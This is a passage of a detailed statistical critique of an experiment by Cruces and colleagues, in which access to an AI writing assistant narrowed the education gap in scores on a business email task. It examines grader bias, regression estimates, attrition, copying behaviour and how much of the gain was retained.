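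A more direct test would subtract the students' marks from GPT-5-mini's and compare the average difference in the treatment and control groups. Cruces and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they plot the two sets of marks against each other, and most emails lie close to the line where the marks are equal. A large bonus for half the emails would probably be visible in the plot, but a small one might not be. The students marked a tenth of the emails, which is too few to measure the narrowing of the education gap from their marks alone. The margin of error would be about three times as wide as in the full experiment, and wider than the 0.41 SD by which the gap fell.

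### What a biased grader could do to the gap

Even if GPT-5-mini scored AI text too generously, this would mostly inflate both education groups' gains by similar amounts. It would narrow the gap only if the lower-education group submitted more AI text. The researchers' classification of the chats implies that about 57% of the lower-education treatment group and 52% of the higher-education treatment group submitted an email made up entirely of the assistant's words. If every such email received an undeserved bonus of one SD, which would be huge, the gap would shrink by only about 0.05 SD. If partly pasted emails are included, the shares are 77% and 78%, and the bonus would have almost no effect on the gap. The results with Haiku and Gemini are consistent with this, because changing the grader changed the size of both groups' gains but hardly changed the difference between them.

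A penalty for clumsy human writing is more worrying, because it could affect the two education groups differently. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two AI graders and found that they gave lower marks than human graders did to essays with informal or non-native phrasing. If GPT-5-mini did the same, and people with less schooling wrote more informally, its scores would have exaggerated the education gap in the control group. The assistant would then have removed the informal phrasing, and with it the penalty, so the gap would appear to narrow more than it did.

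Compression at the top of the scale could have a similar effect. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) compared GPT-4 with human raters on essays from two American exams, the GRE and Praxis. GPT-4 typically scored weak essays a point higher than the human raters did, and scored essays that had earned the top mark of 6 a point lower. A grader that scored this way would make strong emails look more alike than they are. Emails written with the assistant scored higher on average, so this could hide some of the education gap remaining among them. The students' marks were close to GPT-5-mini's in level as well as in order, which is some evidence against a large distortion.

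A penalty for clumsy writing is partly legitimate, since spelling, clarity and tone are worth a third of the score. It would be a problem if clumsy writing also lowered the content mark. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* found severe bias in essays but not in mathematics, where an informally worded answer can still be plainly correct. Checking whether an email names the new grill cooks as the cause of the delays is closer to grading mathematics than to grading an essay. The education gap in finding the root cause also narrowed with the assistant, which would be hard to explain by a grader's preference for better writing alone.

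## How access to AI changed the education gap

Once every email had a score, Cruces and colleagues could estimate all four group averages with a single regression, an equation that predicts a person's score from the groups they belong to.

### The equation

Score = β₀ + β₁ × Higher + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (Higher × AI) + u

"Higher" is 1 for people in the higher-education group and 0 for those in the lower-education group. "AI" is 1 for anyone the software assigned to have the assistant, whether or not they used it, and 0 for everyone else. Their product is 1 only for people in the higher-education group who were assigned the assistant. The last term, *u*, covers everything else that affects an email's quality. Because the variables are all 0 or 1, the equation reproduces the four averages exactly.

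| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Average of the lower-education group without AI | 0 | 0.060 |
| β₁ | Education gap without AI | 0.548 | 0.086 |
| β₂ | Effect of access on the lower-education group | 1.242 | 0.088 |
| β₃ | Change in the education gap due to access | −0.408 | 0.122 |

The first coefficient is zero by construction, because the unit of measurement takes that group's average as its starting point. The other averages follow by addition:

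Lower-education group with AI = β₀ + β₂ = 1.242

Higher-education group without AI = β₀ + β₁ = 0.548

Higher-education group with AI = β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ = 0.548 + 1.242 − 0.408 = 1.382

Access therefore raised the higher-education average by 1.382 − 0.548 = 0.834 SD, against 1.242 SD for the lower-education group. Both are big effects, and the second is about half as large again as the first. The difference between them, 0.408, is also the fall in the education gap. (Subtracting the rounded gaps, 0.548 and 0.139, gives 0.409.)

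People with less schooling who had the assistant also outscored people with more schooling who didn't, by about 0.69 SD. Cruces and colleagues describe the first group's average as more than twice the second's. The difference is well established, but the ratio means little because it depends on where the scale's zero is set. Here, zero is the average score of the lower-education control group rather than the score of an email that earned no points.

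### How firm is "three-quarters"?

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if a team repeated the experiment with new participants. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate and covers values reasonably compatible with the data. For the change in the gap, the interval runs from −0.65 to −0.17 SD. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the narrowing, but its true size could be less than half the estimate or more than one and a half times the estimate.

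The change in the gap is harder to pin down than any single average because it combines the errors in all four:

√(0.060² + 0.065² + 0.061² + 0.059²) ≈ 0.12

That uncertainty tends to disappear when people quote the result as a percentage. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, for example, lists among the article's key insights a randomized experiment in which AI removed "roughly three-quarters" of the difference in productivity between people with more schooling and people with less. Cruces and colleagues report no margin of error for the share of the gap closed, but their standard errors are enough to work out an approximate one:

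Share closed = 1 − (gap with AI / gap without AI) = 1 − 0.139 / 0.548 ≈ 75%

Standard error ≈ √[(0.087 / 0.548)² + (0.139 × 0.086 / 0.548²)²] ≈ 0.16

The second line uses the delta method, a standard approximation for the error in a ratio. It gives a 95% interval of 43% to 107%, where a value above 100% would mean the lower-education group had overtaken the other. The delta method can be unreliable when the ratio's denominator is uncertain. Fieller's method handles that case better and gives 38% to 106%. So the assistant closed between about two-fifths of the gap and all of it, with three-quarters as the best estimate.

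Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimated gap with AI, 0.139 SD. Its p-value is 0.110, so if the two groups were equal with the assistant, a difference at least this large would appear about 11% of the time. The 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.31 SD, so the data are compatible both with no remaining gap and with one more than half the size of the original.

Cruces and colleagues call the remaining gap "large and economically meaningful" while noting that it falls just short of statistical significance. "Large" seems too strong for a gap that puts the average higher-education participant ahead of only about 56% of the lower-education group. The team also explains why the gap doesn't disappear, which assumes that some gap remains. That assumption is probably right, since 0.139 is still the best estimate and a clearer education gap returned in the follow-up questions. But the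 gap in task scores that they are explaining may be very small.

### Content, writing and the root cause

The gap in content scores narrowed by nearly the same proportion as the gap in writing scores. The convergence therefore went beyond spelling, layout and the fluent prose that is a chatbot's most obvious contribution to an email.

| | Lower-education, without AI | Lower-education, with AI | Higher-education, without AI | Higher-education, with AI | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
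|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (SD) | 0 | 1.242 | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.548 | 0.139 |
| Content (SD) | 0 | 1.166 | 0.525 | 1.302 | 0.525 | 0.136 |
| Writing (SD) | 0 | 1.201 | 0.503 | 1.323 | 0.503 | 0.122 |
| Found the root cause | 49.5% | 84.1% | 64.7% | 88.1% | 15.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Minutes taken | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 8.9 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

The assistant closed 74% of the gap in content and 76% of the gap in writing. Neither remaining gap is statistically distinguishable from zero.

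One outcome was whether participants found the root cause of the problem. In the burger version, this meant noticing that the North branch's grill cooks were new. Across versions, about half of the lower-education group and nearly two-thirds of the higher-education group found the cause without the assistant. With the assistant, more than four-fifths of both groups did. The gap fell by 11.2 percentage points (standard error 4.8), so the evidence for narrowing is weaker for this outcome than for the overall score.

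With access to the assistant, the share of people who missed the cause fell from 50.5% to 15.9% in the lower-education group, a reduction of 69%, and from 35.3% to 11.9% in the higher-education group, a reduction of 66%. The gap narrowed because people with less schooling had more failures to begin with. There is little sign that the assistant prevented a larger share of failures in their group than in the other.

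This changes how one should think about the equalizing effect, at least for this outcome. A tool that fixes the same fraction of everyone's mistakes will shrink a gap measured in percentage points, without any special affinity between the tool and people with less schooling. It would also shrink the gap between any other two groups that start with different failure rates, such as experienced and inexperienced workers. (These are net figures. A few people may have missed the cause because the assistant misled them, and the averages can't show that.)

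### Time and perceived difficulty

Access to the assistant saved the lower-education group about 58 seconds on average and the higher-education group about 91 seconds. The higher-education group finished 16 seconds sooner than the lower-education group without AI and 50 seconds sooner with it. This change of 33 seconds has a standard error of 43, so it could easily be due to chance. The assistant did not narrow the gap in speed as it did in quality.

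Economists normally use "productivity" to mean output per hour, but participants earned more for better answers and nothing extra for faster ones, so they had little reason to hurry. Speed would matter more to an employer who needs fifty emails answered in a day than it did in the experiment, and the more educated group kept whatever small speed advantage it had.

The gap in perceived difficulty did not narrow either. In both education groups, participants with the assistant were about 7 percentage points more likely to call the task easy or very easy, so people with less schooling still found it harder than people with more. This increase is small beside the 1.242 SD gain in the score, so many people evidently wrote a much better email than they would have alone but still didn't think the task was easy.

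### The spread inside each group

The published standard errors contain another result that Cruces and colleagues don't spell out. The standard error of an average equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of people. Turning this around gives the spread of scores within each group:

Standard deviation = standard error × √(number of people)

| | People | Standard error | Standard deviation |
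|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-education group, without AI | 276 | 0.060 | 1.00 |
| Lower-education group, with AI | 244 | 0.065 | 1.02 |
| Higher-education group, without AI | 336 | 0.061 | 1.12 |
| Higher-education group, with AI | 318 | 0.059 | 1.05 |

The AI assistant raised the lower-education group's average score by more than a standard deviation but left the spread of scores within that group almost unchanged. In the higher-education group, the spread fell by about 6%. People with the same level of schooling still wrote emails of very different quality, even with the same tool.

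The average gap between two groups can narrow while the differences within each group stay the same. Suppose three people with less schooling would score 2, 4 and 6 without AI, and three people with more schooling would score 4, 6 and 8. The averages are 4 and 6. If the assistant adds 3 points to every score in the first group and 2 points to every score in the second, the first group scores 5, 7 and 9 and the second scores 6, 8 and 10. The gap between the averages falls from 2 points to 1, but the scores within each group are as spread out as before.

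Those new scores may not follow the order in which people would have ranked without AI. Someone who would have scored 2 alone might now score 9, while someone who would have scored 6 might now score 5. The averages and the spread would be the same as if everyone had kept their rank. Each participant wrote only one email, so the experiment can't show how well anyone would have done in the other condition. Researchers therefore can't use it to test whether the weakest writers within an education group gained the most, which is the question most studies inside firms have addressed.

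The unchanged spread within groups counts against one simple explanation of the result, that AI pulled people toward a common level. The tool in the example of the six job applicants did this by raising every score below 70 to 70. Such a tool narrows the differences within groups as well as between them.

Part of the reason may be that some people had the assistant and didn't use it. In the lower-education treatment group, 19% never sent it a message during the task. If they scored about the same as the control group on average, the other 81% must have averaged roughly 1.53 SD for the whole group to average 1.242. The gap between users and non-users would then account for about a third of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the group's scores. Users' scores would vary less than the control group's, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, but the gap between users and non-users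 would offset this in the treatment group as a whole.

The averages and spreads above also imply that education group accounted for about 6% of the variance in scores without AI and less than 1% with it. The standard deviation across all participants was about 1.10 without AI and 1.04 with it, so closing three-quarters of the gap between the education groups made scores only slightly more equal overall.

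### A ceiling on scores

No email can score more than 10. If the assistant brought many people close to that limit, those who started higher would have had less room to improve, and the gap would have narrowed simply because of the scoring limit.

Cruces and colleagues reply that most participants did not score near the limit of 10. Among participants with the assistant, about 13% of the lower-education group and 21% of the higher-education group scored between 9.75 and 10, so the assistant did not make nearly every email perfect. But the limit affected more people in the higher-education group, so it probably hid a little of that group's advantage.

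As a rough calculation, if every email in the top band were half an SD better than the scale could record, the higher-education average would rise by 0.105 SD and the lower-education average by 0.065. The gap with AI would then be about 0.18 instead of 0.139, and the assistant would still have closed about 67% of the original gap. If those emails were a full SD better, which seems like a lot for text that already scores at least 9.75, it would have closed 60%. Both figures leave out the same correction for top emails in the control group, which would probably widen the starting gap.

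The gap narrowed by a similar amount when measured by Elo ratings, which have no maximum and so allow a check without guesswork.

The top band also contains the best evidence in the task scores that some education gap remained. The difference between 21% and 13% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. However, the team didn't register this cut-off as an outcome, and a different one might have given a less clear result. The difference still suggests that people with more schooling were more likely to produce nearly flawless emails, even though the average scores were close.

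### The people who left

Of the 1,795 people randomly assigned to a group, 35% did not finish. Dropout after assignment is a bigger problem than dropout before it, because having the assistant could affect who stays. The assistant might keep people who would otherwise have given up on a hard email, or the tutorial might drive away people short of time. The treatment and control groups would then no longer be comparable.

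Completion rates were similar with and without the assistant. Cruces and colleagues report that 66% of the lower-education group finished without it and 67% with it, compared with 66% and 63% of the higher-education group. These differences are within the range of chance. Those who finished also resembled those who didn't, although lower-education finishers were about a year younger on average and somewhat less likely to be women. Among finishers, the treatment and control groups had similar ages, jobs and experience within each level of schooling. However, none of these characteristics measures how well a person writes or reasons, so the groups could still differ in those abilities.

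Among participants with higher education, the dropout rate was three or four percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group. If the control group had dropped out at the same rate, it would have had about 19 fewer finishers. In the worst case, those 19 would have been its best writers. Assuming roughly normal scores, removing them would lower the higher-education control average by about 0.13 SD, from 0.548 to around 0.41. The gap would then have narrowed by about 0.27 SD instead of 0.408, and the assistant would have closed about two-thirds of it.

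Most of the result therefore holds even under an unlucky pattern of dropout of this size. The calculation assumes that access to the assistant either led some people to stay or led some to leave, but not both. If it did both, the mix of people who remained could have changed more than the similar completion rates suggest.

### Control participants who used AI anyway

Participants had promised not to consult outside sources, but they were at home with a web browser. The survey page recorded whether they left it and showed a reminder to those who did. During the task, 31% of the control group left the page at least once, compared with 19% of the treatment group.

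Leaving the page doesn't prove that someone used AI, so Cruces and colleagues also examined snapshots of each answer, taken every minute. They counted someone as a suspected AI user if the person left the page and the snapshots showed either direct evidence in the text, such as emojis, bullet points or a stray piece of a chatbot conversation, or a jump of more than 75 words between two snapshots. That many words are hard to type in a minute but easy to paste. Among treatment participants, the largest jump was typically 198 words for those who used the assistant and 28 for those who didn't.

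This test identified 13% of the control group as probable AI users, about half of them based on direct evidence. The true share could be higher. The team set the 75-word limit so that a quarter of the treatment group's AI users were at or below it, which means anyone in the control group who worked like that quarter would have escaped that part of the test. A participant who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and retyped it in their own words would have left no trace. But someone who drafted an answer in a word processor and pasted it in would be mistaken for an AI user.

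AI use in the control group raises the average that the treatment group is compared with, so Cruces and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative. That must be right for the effect on each education group, but not necessarily for the education gap. Suspected AI use was more common among control participants with more schooling (15%) than among those with less (11%), so it may have inflated the 0.548 figure.

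If outside AI added 1.5 SD to the score of everyone who used it, it would have raised the control group's average by 0.225 SD among people with more education and 0.165 SD among those with less. The gap without any AI would then have been about 0.49 SD, and the assistant would have closed 72% of it. If people with less education gained more from outside AI, as they did from the assistant, that would roughly offset the other group's greater use of it. The conclusion doesn't change much in either case.

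### Access and use

In the treatment group, 84% of participants used the assistant for the task (81% of those with less schooling and 86% of those with more). The estimates so far are intent-to-treat effects, meaning they include everyone who had access, whether or not they used it. This preserves the benefit of random assignment, because access was assigned at random but participants chose whether to use the assistant. It is also the effect an employer can expect from giving people an optional tool.

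One can estimate the effect of using AI by dividing the effect of access by the increase in AI use that access caused. Access raised the share using AI by 70 percentage points in the lower-education group, from 11% to 81%, and by 71 points in the higher-education group, from 15% to 86%.

Lower-education group: 1.242 / 0.70 ≈ 1.77 SD

Higher-education group: 0.834 / 0.71 ≈ 1.17 SD

The effects are larger, but their ratio barely changes because the two divisors are nearly the same. These estimates apply to people who used AI because the experiment offered it, and they assume that access changed scores only through use. That assumption is plausible but not certain. For example, the tutorial might have put some people in a better frame of mind for the task even if they never opened the chat again.

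If everyone in the treatment group had used the assistant, and the non-users had gained as much as the users did, the average would have been about 1.58 SD for the lower-education group and 1.55 SD for the higher-education group, which would have closed the gap. That is a strong assumption, because people who ignored the assistant may have had the least to gain from it or might have used it badly. But the calculation shows that a modest difference in use between the education groups, together with the larger benefit to people with less schooling, is enough to produce a remaining gap of the size that the team found.

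### Where to divide the groups

Within the lower-education group, more of the control participants had only a high school diploma (69% against 59%). Dropout didn't cause this imbalance, because it was already there when the software assigned people to groups. Among all 1,795 people assigned, the difference in the share with only a high school diploma has a p-value of 0.003. This is less alarming because the team compared thirteen characteristics, and a joint test of all of them gives a p-value of 0.172, which is consistent with chance.

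The imbalance is too small to matter much, and one of the checks on the education cut-off removes it. In that check, Cruces and colleagues exclude everyone with an unfinished degree. Both with and without the assistant, the lower-education group then includes only people who stopped at high school, and the higher-education group includes only people who completed a program. About 800 participants remain, and the results stay close to the main estimates.

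That check is also the most natural version of the question for readers outside Argentina, because it compares people who never started a degree with people who finished one. Its smaller sample makes it less precise, with a margin of error about a fifth wider. The gap still narrowed when the team adjusted for task version, age, gender, employment, work experience and schooling, and when it dropped 25 very low-quality answers.

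## How each group used the assistant

Of the 562 participants in the treatment group, 471 sent the assistant at least one message during the task. Of these, 198 were in the lower-education group and 273 in the higher-education group. Cruces and colleagues used these participants' conversations to look for reasons the education gap narrowed so much and why some of it seemed to remain.

### Classifying the conversations

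The researchers had a language model label each conversation. The labels record which parts of the task the participant asked for help with, how detailed their instructions were, what they did with the assistant's text and how they organized the conversation.

The researchers measured how much of the task each participant asked the assistant about, weighting each of the four graded parts by its share of the content points. In the burger version, someone who asked only whether the delivery platform was to blame would score 20%. Someone who asked only for a solution would score 40%, and someone who pasted in Ramiro's whole email would score 100%.

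Two indexes measure the quality of participants' instructions to the assistant. The reasoning index is higher for participants who asked the assistant to justify its answer with data, check one source against another or compare several solutions, and for those who supplied context it lacked, such as the boss's email. The drafting index covers instructions about the text itself, such as its tone, length and audience, or the points it had to keep. Both indexes are expressed in standard deviations among lower-education users.

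Full copying means that all the text in the final email came from the assistant, whether from one reply or several. The category includes both people who pasted the first reply without reading it and people who picked the best paragraph from each of three replies.

The researchers counted a conversation as structured if at least two of the participant's messages developed the task, for example by adding context or asking a new analytical question. Asking for a shorter version didn't count as developing the task. They also recorded whether the first message was specific, and whether people who sent more than two messages asked the assistant to add to or improve its earlier answers.

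Cruces and colleagues report checking the grades against human judgment, but they report no such check for these labels. If the model made random mistakes in labeling, the two education groups would look more alike than they were.

### Similar amounts of help, slightly different habits

| Among people who used the assistant | Lower-education group | Higher-education group |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 2.8 | 3.0 |
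| Characters sent | 794 | 847 |
| Share of the task they sought help with | 60.8% | 61.5% |
| Asked for a full draft | 70.2% | 65.2% |
| Specific first message | 28.8% | 35.5% |
| Asked for additions or improvements | 46.5% | 47.3% |
| Structured conversation | 14.1% | 21.6% |
| Email copied in full from the assistant | 70.2% | 60.1% |
| Email copied in part | 24.2% | 30.8% |
| Email paraphrased the assistant | 4.5% | 7.3% |
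| Email used none of the assistant's text | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The two groups used the assistant to almost the same extent. Participants in both groups sent nearly three messages on average and sought help with about 61% of the task. About 67% of all users asked for a complete draft. Only 3.5% of the lower-education group and 2.2% of the higher-education group wrote their own draft and asked the assistant to edit it.

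The messages were also short. Ramiro's email is about 1,000 characters long in English translation, more than the average user sent in the whole conversation, so many people can't have pasted it in. This probably explains why people sought help with only 61% of the task on average, since pasting in the email would have covered all of it.

The higher-education group gave slightly more detailed instructions for reasoning, by 0.174 standard deviations. If scores on this index are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen user from that group would score higher than one from the lower-education group about 55% of the time. Users in the higher-education group were also 1.5 times as likely to hold a structured conversation, though nearly four-fifths of them did not.

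Only three of the paper's sixteen comparisons between the groups are statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level: the reasoning index, structured conversations and full copying. With sixteen independent comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two significant results on average. Cruces and colleagues say they are interested here in the size and pattern of the differences rather than in formal tests, and the evidence doesn't support much more than a description of those differences. Prior experience could also explain some of the higher-education group's habits, since more of its members had used AI before.

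The difference in copying resembles one found among people applying for real jobs. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined how long workers spent editing cover letters that an AI tool had drafted. About 68% of those with below-median writing ability spent less than a minute on average, compared with 51% of those above the median. Weak writers have good reason to leave a well-written letter alone, so spending less time on edits doesn't necessarily indicate carelessness.

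Copying the assistant's text in full seems to have worked at least as well as changing it. People who copied in full scored 0.11 SD higher on average than people who copied in part, a difference that could easily be chance, and 0.75 SD higher than the 29 who paraphrased. The paper compares all three kinds of user with those who took none of the assistant's text, but there were only seven of those, so the differences between the three are more informative. The higher-education group's lower rate of full copying therefore can't by itself explain why it scored higher. Based on these scores, its copying habits would predict an average about 0.04 SD lower than the other group's.

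### Asking about the whole task

Among users, the share of the task that people sought help with accounts for 42% of the variation in scores. On the fitted line, people who sought help with every part scored about 1.5 SD higher than people who sought help with none. The reasoning index alone accounts for about 10% of the variation, the drafting index for 4% and the organization of the conversation for 15%. All the measures together account for about 49%, only about 7 percentage points more than the share of the task alone.

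The experiment randomly assigned access to the assistant, but participants chose how to use it, so asking about everything may not account for the whole 1.5 SD difference in scores. A careful participant who notices all four requests in Ramiro's email and puts them to the assistant would probably have answered all four without AI as well. Some of that person's higher score comes from careful reading, which also led to the better prompt.

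The bias can also make seeking help look less useful than it is. Someone who sees at once that the couriers are only two minutes slower at the North branch doesn't need to ask about the delivery platform, and scores well while seeking less help.

Cruces and colleagues describe these results as associations, and the same caution applies to other experiments that randomize access to AI but only observe how people use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) groups together several such studies. In one study of software engineers learning a new library, those who engaged with the AI learned more than those who delegated to it, but the engineers had chosen how to use it themselves.

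Still, some of the association is probably causal, because the assistant could easily leave out a question from the boss's email if the participant hadn't included it in the prompt. We don't know how much of the 1.5 SD this explains. Researchers could find out by randomly giving some participants a button that sends the whole email to the assistant.

### The explanation Cruces and colleagues give

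Cruces and colleagues argue that the assistant helps people with less schooling more because it supplies skills in which they are weaker on average: structuring the problem, organizing an argument and writing clearly.

Users still have to decide what to ask, judge the reply and fit the useful parts into an answer. Cruces and co-authors argue that these steps continue to draw on human capital. They point out that the higher-education group gave more detailed instructions, had more structured conversations and mixed AI text with their own writing to a greater extent. They argue that this helps explain why the gap did not close completely.

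The chats fit this explanation's account of why the gap narrowed. People with less schooling sought help with as much of the task as everyone else. If they had been unable to get useful help from the assistant, it could have widened the gap.

The explanation for the remaining gap is weaker. Multiplying the difference between the groups in each habit by that habit's association with scores gives the score difference that the habit would predict. This calculation favors the explanation because it assumes that each association is entirely causal.

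| Aspect of use | Predicted lead of the higher-education users (SD) |
|---|---|
| Share of the task they sought help with | 0.01 |
| Detail of instructions for reasoning | 0.04 |
| Type of drafting help they asked for | −0.03 |
| Detail of instructions for drafting | 0.01 |
| Copying and paraphrasing | −0.04 |
| Organization of the conversation | 0.06 |

These figures are calculated from the published averages and regressions. They overlap because people who organize a conversation well also tend to give detailed instructions, so they shouldn't be added up. The largest is less than half of the 0.139 SD gap among people with access. The share of the task that people sought help with is the best predictor of individual scores, but it accounts for almost none of the gap because the two groups were so similar on it.

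People who had the assistant but didn't use it could account for the whole 0.139 SD gap. If so, there may be no gap among users for more skillful prompting to explain. Cruces and colleagues could settle this by publishing the users' average scores for each education group.

### What copying alone would do

If most people hand in the assistant's text, their scores will reflect the assistant's ability rather than their own, which would narrow the gap. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't assume anything about which abilities people lack.

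Suppose each education group has ten people. Without AI, the lower-education group averages 4 points out of 10 and the higher-education group averages 6. With AI, eight people in each group copy an answer worth 8 points, while the other two write their own and score their group's old average.

Lower-education average = (8 × 8 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 7.2

Higher-education average = (8 × 8 + 2 × 6) / 10 = 7.6

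The gap falls from 2 points to 0.4, and the lower-education group gains twice as much (3.2 points against 1.6). Nobody in the example used the assistant more skillfully than anyone else, and the assistant didn't supply some ability that one group particularly lacked. In general, if a share *c* of each group copies an answer of the same quality:

Gap with AI = (1 − *c*) × gap without AI

The quality of the copied answer doesn't affect the share of the gap that closes. If that answer were worth only 5 points, the averages would be 4.8 and 5.2, and the gap would still be 0.4. The assistant would have closed 80% of the gap, even though the higher-education group would do worse than without AI. Closing a large share of the gap therefore doesn't prove that a tool is good.

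This arithmetic fits the experiment remarkably well. Counting everyone with access, 77% of the lower-education group and 78% of the higher-education group submitted an email that they had copied from the assistant in full or in part. Suppose the rest scored the same as their control groups. For the lower-education group to reach its actual average of 1.242 SD, the copied emails must have averaged about 1.62 SD. If copied emails in the higher-education group were exactly as good, then:

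Higher-education average with AI = 0.78 × 1.62 + 0.22 × 0.548 ≈ 1.38

The actual figure is 1.382. Copying alone can therefore reproduce both the narrowing and the remaining gap, even if the two groups of copiers are equally skilled.

The match is less impressive than it looks because the remaining gap has a wide margin of error, and any copying rate above about 45% would give a gap within that margin. The calculation also treats partly copied emails as if participants had added nothing of their own.

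The spread of scores is a bigger problem for this explanation. If every copied email had been equally good, the standard deviation of scores in the lower-education treatment group would have been about 0.84, but it was about 1.02. The copied emails must therefore have varied a good deal in quality, with a standard deviation of about two-thirds by the calculation above.

The chats suggest that the assistant did not bring everyone's score to the same level because the quality of its answer depended on the question. Two people who both copied its reply could get very different scores. One who had pasted in the whole email would probably have done very well, while one who had asked only about the delivery platform would have submitted a fluent email that left out most of what the boss wanted.

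What people asked the assistant could thus greatly affect their own scores but have little effect on the gap between education groups, because schooling hardly predicted what they asked. This seems the most plausible reading of the chat logs. Skill in using AI could still matter on this reading, but in this task that skill mostly meant giving the assistant the whole question, which people with more schooling were barely more likely to do.

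Other research suggests that skill with AI is different from academic ability. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject on their own with either a chatbot or traditional resources. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained from AI. The gains went mainly to people who were good at getting useful answers from the chatbot, filtering them and checking them, while people who were poor at this gained little or did worse. The study did not randomly assign this ability either, so the gains may be due to something related to it, such as patience.

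### Evidence that would separate the explanations

No version of the paper reports what GPT-4.1 would have scored if the researchers had given it the report and the boss's email and graded its reply like any other. If it scored about 1.6 SD, the people who copied from it added nothing on average. If it scored much higher, people lost points by making incomplete requests. If it scored lower, people must have improved on its work by choosing and combining its answers, as Cruces and colleagues suggest.

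Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, had this kind of benchmark. Their data came from 667 people who took a multiple-choice test on physics, math and moral problems. The participants began without help and later worked with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which got only 39% right alone, raised people's scores by about 16 percentage points. Users also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they can't simply have been adopting its answers.

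Because the same people worked both with and without AI, Riedl and Weidmann could also compare their abilities in the two conditions. They estimated a correlation of 0.34. It would be about zero if people merely passed on the AI's answers, and about 1 if AI simply amplified existing skill. With AI, the variance in ability fell by about 59%, or roughly 35% in standard deviation. AI therefore made people more equal and changed their ranking, but those who were more able without it still tended to do better with it.

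This is evidence against the idea that people generally just copy a chatbot's answers, but it is weaker evidence about the emails in Argentina. A multiple-choice question has one short answer, which people can easily check against their own. The boss's email called for several paragraphs, and most people with the assistant were willing to submit its paragraphs unchanged.

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalyzed a set of experiments in which people received an AI's advice and its reasons but couldn't reply. Compared with people working alone, those with AI did better where the advice was right and worse on every question where it was wrong. It would be useful to test the same contrast in a business task. A capable model could find the cause in the report for all three versions of the boss's email. If Cruces and co-authors added a version that GPT-4.1 tended to get wrong, people in both education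 groups who copied its answer would fail, while those who checked its reasoning would do better. If schooling helps people evaluate AI output, the education gap should widen again.

Cruces and colleagues could, without running a new experiment, compare scores between the two education groups among only the people who copied the assistant's text in full. If copying alone explains the narrowing, the two groups should score about the same. If people with more schooling get better text out of the assistant, they should score higher even though they added no words of their own. But people chose whether to copy, so the kinds of people who did may differ between the groups.

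A stronger test would add a third randomly assigned group that could ask the assistant anything but would get advice rather than drafts and could not paste its text. If the assistant helps mainly by supplying structure that people with less schooling lack, they should still gain more than others from advice alone. If the gap narrowed because both education groups submitted the assistant's writing, most of the narrowing should disappear.

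## Performance after the assistant was removed

Cruces and colleagues also measured more directly how much participants had taken in. As soon as people submitted their email, the researchers removed the assistant and asked everyone three more questions about the same problem. They had announced these questions before the task and said that the answers would count toward the gift cards, so participants who used the assistant had some reason to read its reply before pasting it.

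### Explaining the problem to the boss

In the burger version, participants read a fictional scenario straight after finishing the task. In the scenario, a week has passed since they emailed Ramiro, who has been ill and hasn't read the email. He is about to go into a meeting about the problem and asks for a brief explanation of the North branch's low ratings. A sentence or two about the slow kitchen and its new grill cooks should be enough.

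The next page has two multiple-choice questions with four options each, one on what the graph showed about orders at the two branches and the other on a fact from the report. In the burger version, the correct fact is that both branches have the same number of grill employees. A random guess has a 25% chance of being right.

The open question counts as much as the two multiple-choice questions together. The unit is again the lower-education control group's standard deviation, now calculated from its follow-up scores.

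| | Lower-education, without earlier AI | Lower-education, with earlier AI | Higher-education, without earlier AI | Higher-education, with earlier AI | Gap without earlier AI | Gap with earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up score (SD) | 0 | 0.171 | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Open question (SD) | 0 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.378 | 0.260 | 0.141 |
| Multiple choice (SD) | 0 | −0.078 | 0.208 | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.211 |

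### How much carried over

Access to the assistant during the task raised the lower-education group's follow-up score by 0.171 SD and the higher-education group's by 0.071 SD. Only the lower-education gain is statistically significant, and only barely, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.34 SD. The higher-education interval runs from −0.09 to 0.23 SD. The evidence that AI did no harm is stronger than the evidence that it helped, because both intervals exclude losses of more than about 0.1 SD.

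The education gap was 0.300 SD among people who had worked without AI and 0.200 SD among people who had had the assistant. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.398). The data are compatible with the assistant having narrowed the gap by 0.33 SD, which would have erased it, or having widened it by 0.13 SD.

After the assistant was removed, the gain was statistically significant only for people with less schooling. But the two groups' gains differ by just 0.100 SD, with a standard error of 0.118, so the experiment gives little reason to think that they differ.

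Cruces and colleagues write that a sizable education gap "re-emerges" in the follow-up. That gap, 0.200, isn't directly comparable to the 0.139 SD gap in the emails, because the units differ and the follow-up separates the education groups less sharply even without AI. Access to the assistant closed about 75% of the gap in the emails and 33% in the follow-up, though the follow-up figure is compatible with zero. On the emails, people with less schooling who had the assistant outscored people with more schooling who didn't by about 0.69 SD. In the follow-up minutes later, they scored 0.13 SD below that group, though this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.131).

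The lower-education group appears to have kept 14% of its gain (0.171 / 1.242). This is probably an underestimate, because three short questions are a noisier measure than a whole email, and noise makes any real difference look smaller in standard deviations. One way to correct for this is to divide each gain by the education gap without AI on the same task. The gain from access was 2.3 times that gap on the email (1.242 / 0.548) and 0.57 times in the follow-up (0.171 / 0.300), so by this measure about 25% of the gain carried over.

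### The answer without the evidence

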